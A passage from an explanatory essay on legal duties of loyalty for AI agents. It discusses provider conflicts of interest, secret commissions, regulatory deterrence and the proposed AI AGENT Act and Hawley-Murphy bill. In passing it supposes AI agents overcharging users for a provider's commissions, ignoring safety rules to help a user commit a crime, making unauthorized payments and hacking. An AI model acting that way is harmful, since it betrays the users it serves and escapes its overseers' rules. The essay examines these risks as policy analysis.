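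Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in finance and health care already manage this conflict. An investment firm's shareholders cannot require it to cheat Ruth. The law can also separate an adviser's pay from the advice by banning commissions. Lange thinks this separation will be harder for assistants that companies train to keep users engaged, because the company's interest then affects how the assistant responds. Lange argues that a provider should stop the conflicted activity if it can neither remove the conflict nor keep it from influencing the system.

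The shareholder objection is therefore stronger for a chatbot companion than for an AI agent that pays bills. A provider can refuse commissions from mattress shops and charge Ruth a higher subscription. It may earn less, but it doesn't have to redesign the model.

The word "agent" may encourage too much trust. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that consumers may assume an AI agent has the same legal duties as a human one. A statutory duty would make this assumption more accurate, but it would not make the software competent. A perfectly loyal provider could still sell Ruth an AI agent that reveals the lowest price she will accept for her car. She should also see how often the agent makes such mistakes in tests.

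Loyalty also should not mean obeying every instruction. An AI agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve one user could help that user commit a crime. Agency law already excuses human agents from following unlawful instructions.

### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose a provider takes secret commissions, and its AI agent costs each of a million users an extra $40. The users lose $40 million in total. To recover $40, a user would first have to discover that a cheaper offer existed, then spend far more than $40 to sue. If 1,000 users noticed and each won a full refund, the provider would pay back $40,000 and keep the other $39.96 million.

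A class action, which combines many small claims in one lawsuit, could make suing worthwhile. But *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that providers' terms often waive class actions and send disputes to private arbitration. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits would not be enough, even if a statute gave users the right to sue.

A regulator can act for all the users at once. If the regulator had a 20 percent chance of discovering the commissions, getting caught would have to cost the provider more than $200 million in total, or $200 per user, to deter it. This is the same calculation as for Daniel's theft, except that the provider may be able to pay.

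The regulator could also raise the chance of detection by making test purchases that differ only in which shop pays a commission. If detection became 80 percent likely, a total cost above $50 million would be enough. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require companies to tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about incidents such as unauthorized actions and financial damage. That would help with visible mistakes, but a company secretly taking commissions is unlikely to report itself.

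### What the AI AGENT Act would do

Senator Warner introduced his AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the bill would require large online platforms to admit registered AI agents on the same terms as their users. The FTC could remove providers from its register if they broke the rules.

The bill would impose duties that a provider's terms could not waive. They include following the user's instructions and expectations, avoiding self-dealing, keeping records that others can audit, and using the care of an ordinarily prudent person. The FTC could seek substantial civil penalties, possibly for each user affected. Per-user penalties would help with the $40 losses, because the total could grow with the number of users even if none of them sued.

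Independent bodies could certify that a provider meets the standards, and the provider would then be legally presumed to comply unless someone proved otherwise. Biometric Update reported that under the June draft, certification would not amount to blanket FTC approval. Users might still mistake it for that, so a certificate should state what the body tested and when.

The bill leaves a large gap in compensation. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not allocate losses when an AI agent with valid credentials acts without authorization. If Ruth's AI agent sent $20,000 to the wrong account, the FTC might penalize the provider, but Ruth could still have to argue with the provider and her bank over who should repay her. Congress could fill the gap by requiring the provider to repay her first.

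The bill is before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and its chances this year look poor. In a September 2026 Reuters interview, *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner himself said he thought Congress could pass only "a set of safety protocols" in the short term.

On October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a separate bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if they knew, or had reason to know, that an AI agent could hack. The bill would not help Ruth if her AI agent bought an overpriced mattress through an ordinary, authorized payment.

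Without waiting for Congress, a provider could promise in its contract to put users' interests ahead of its own, refuse commissions from sellers, and exclude disloyalty from its $240 liability cap. Ruth could then sue for breach of contract, and if the provider had lied about the commissions, the FTC could use its existing power to act against deceptive practices.
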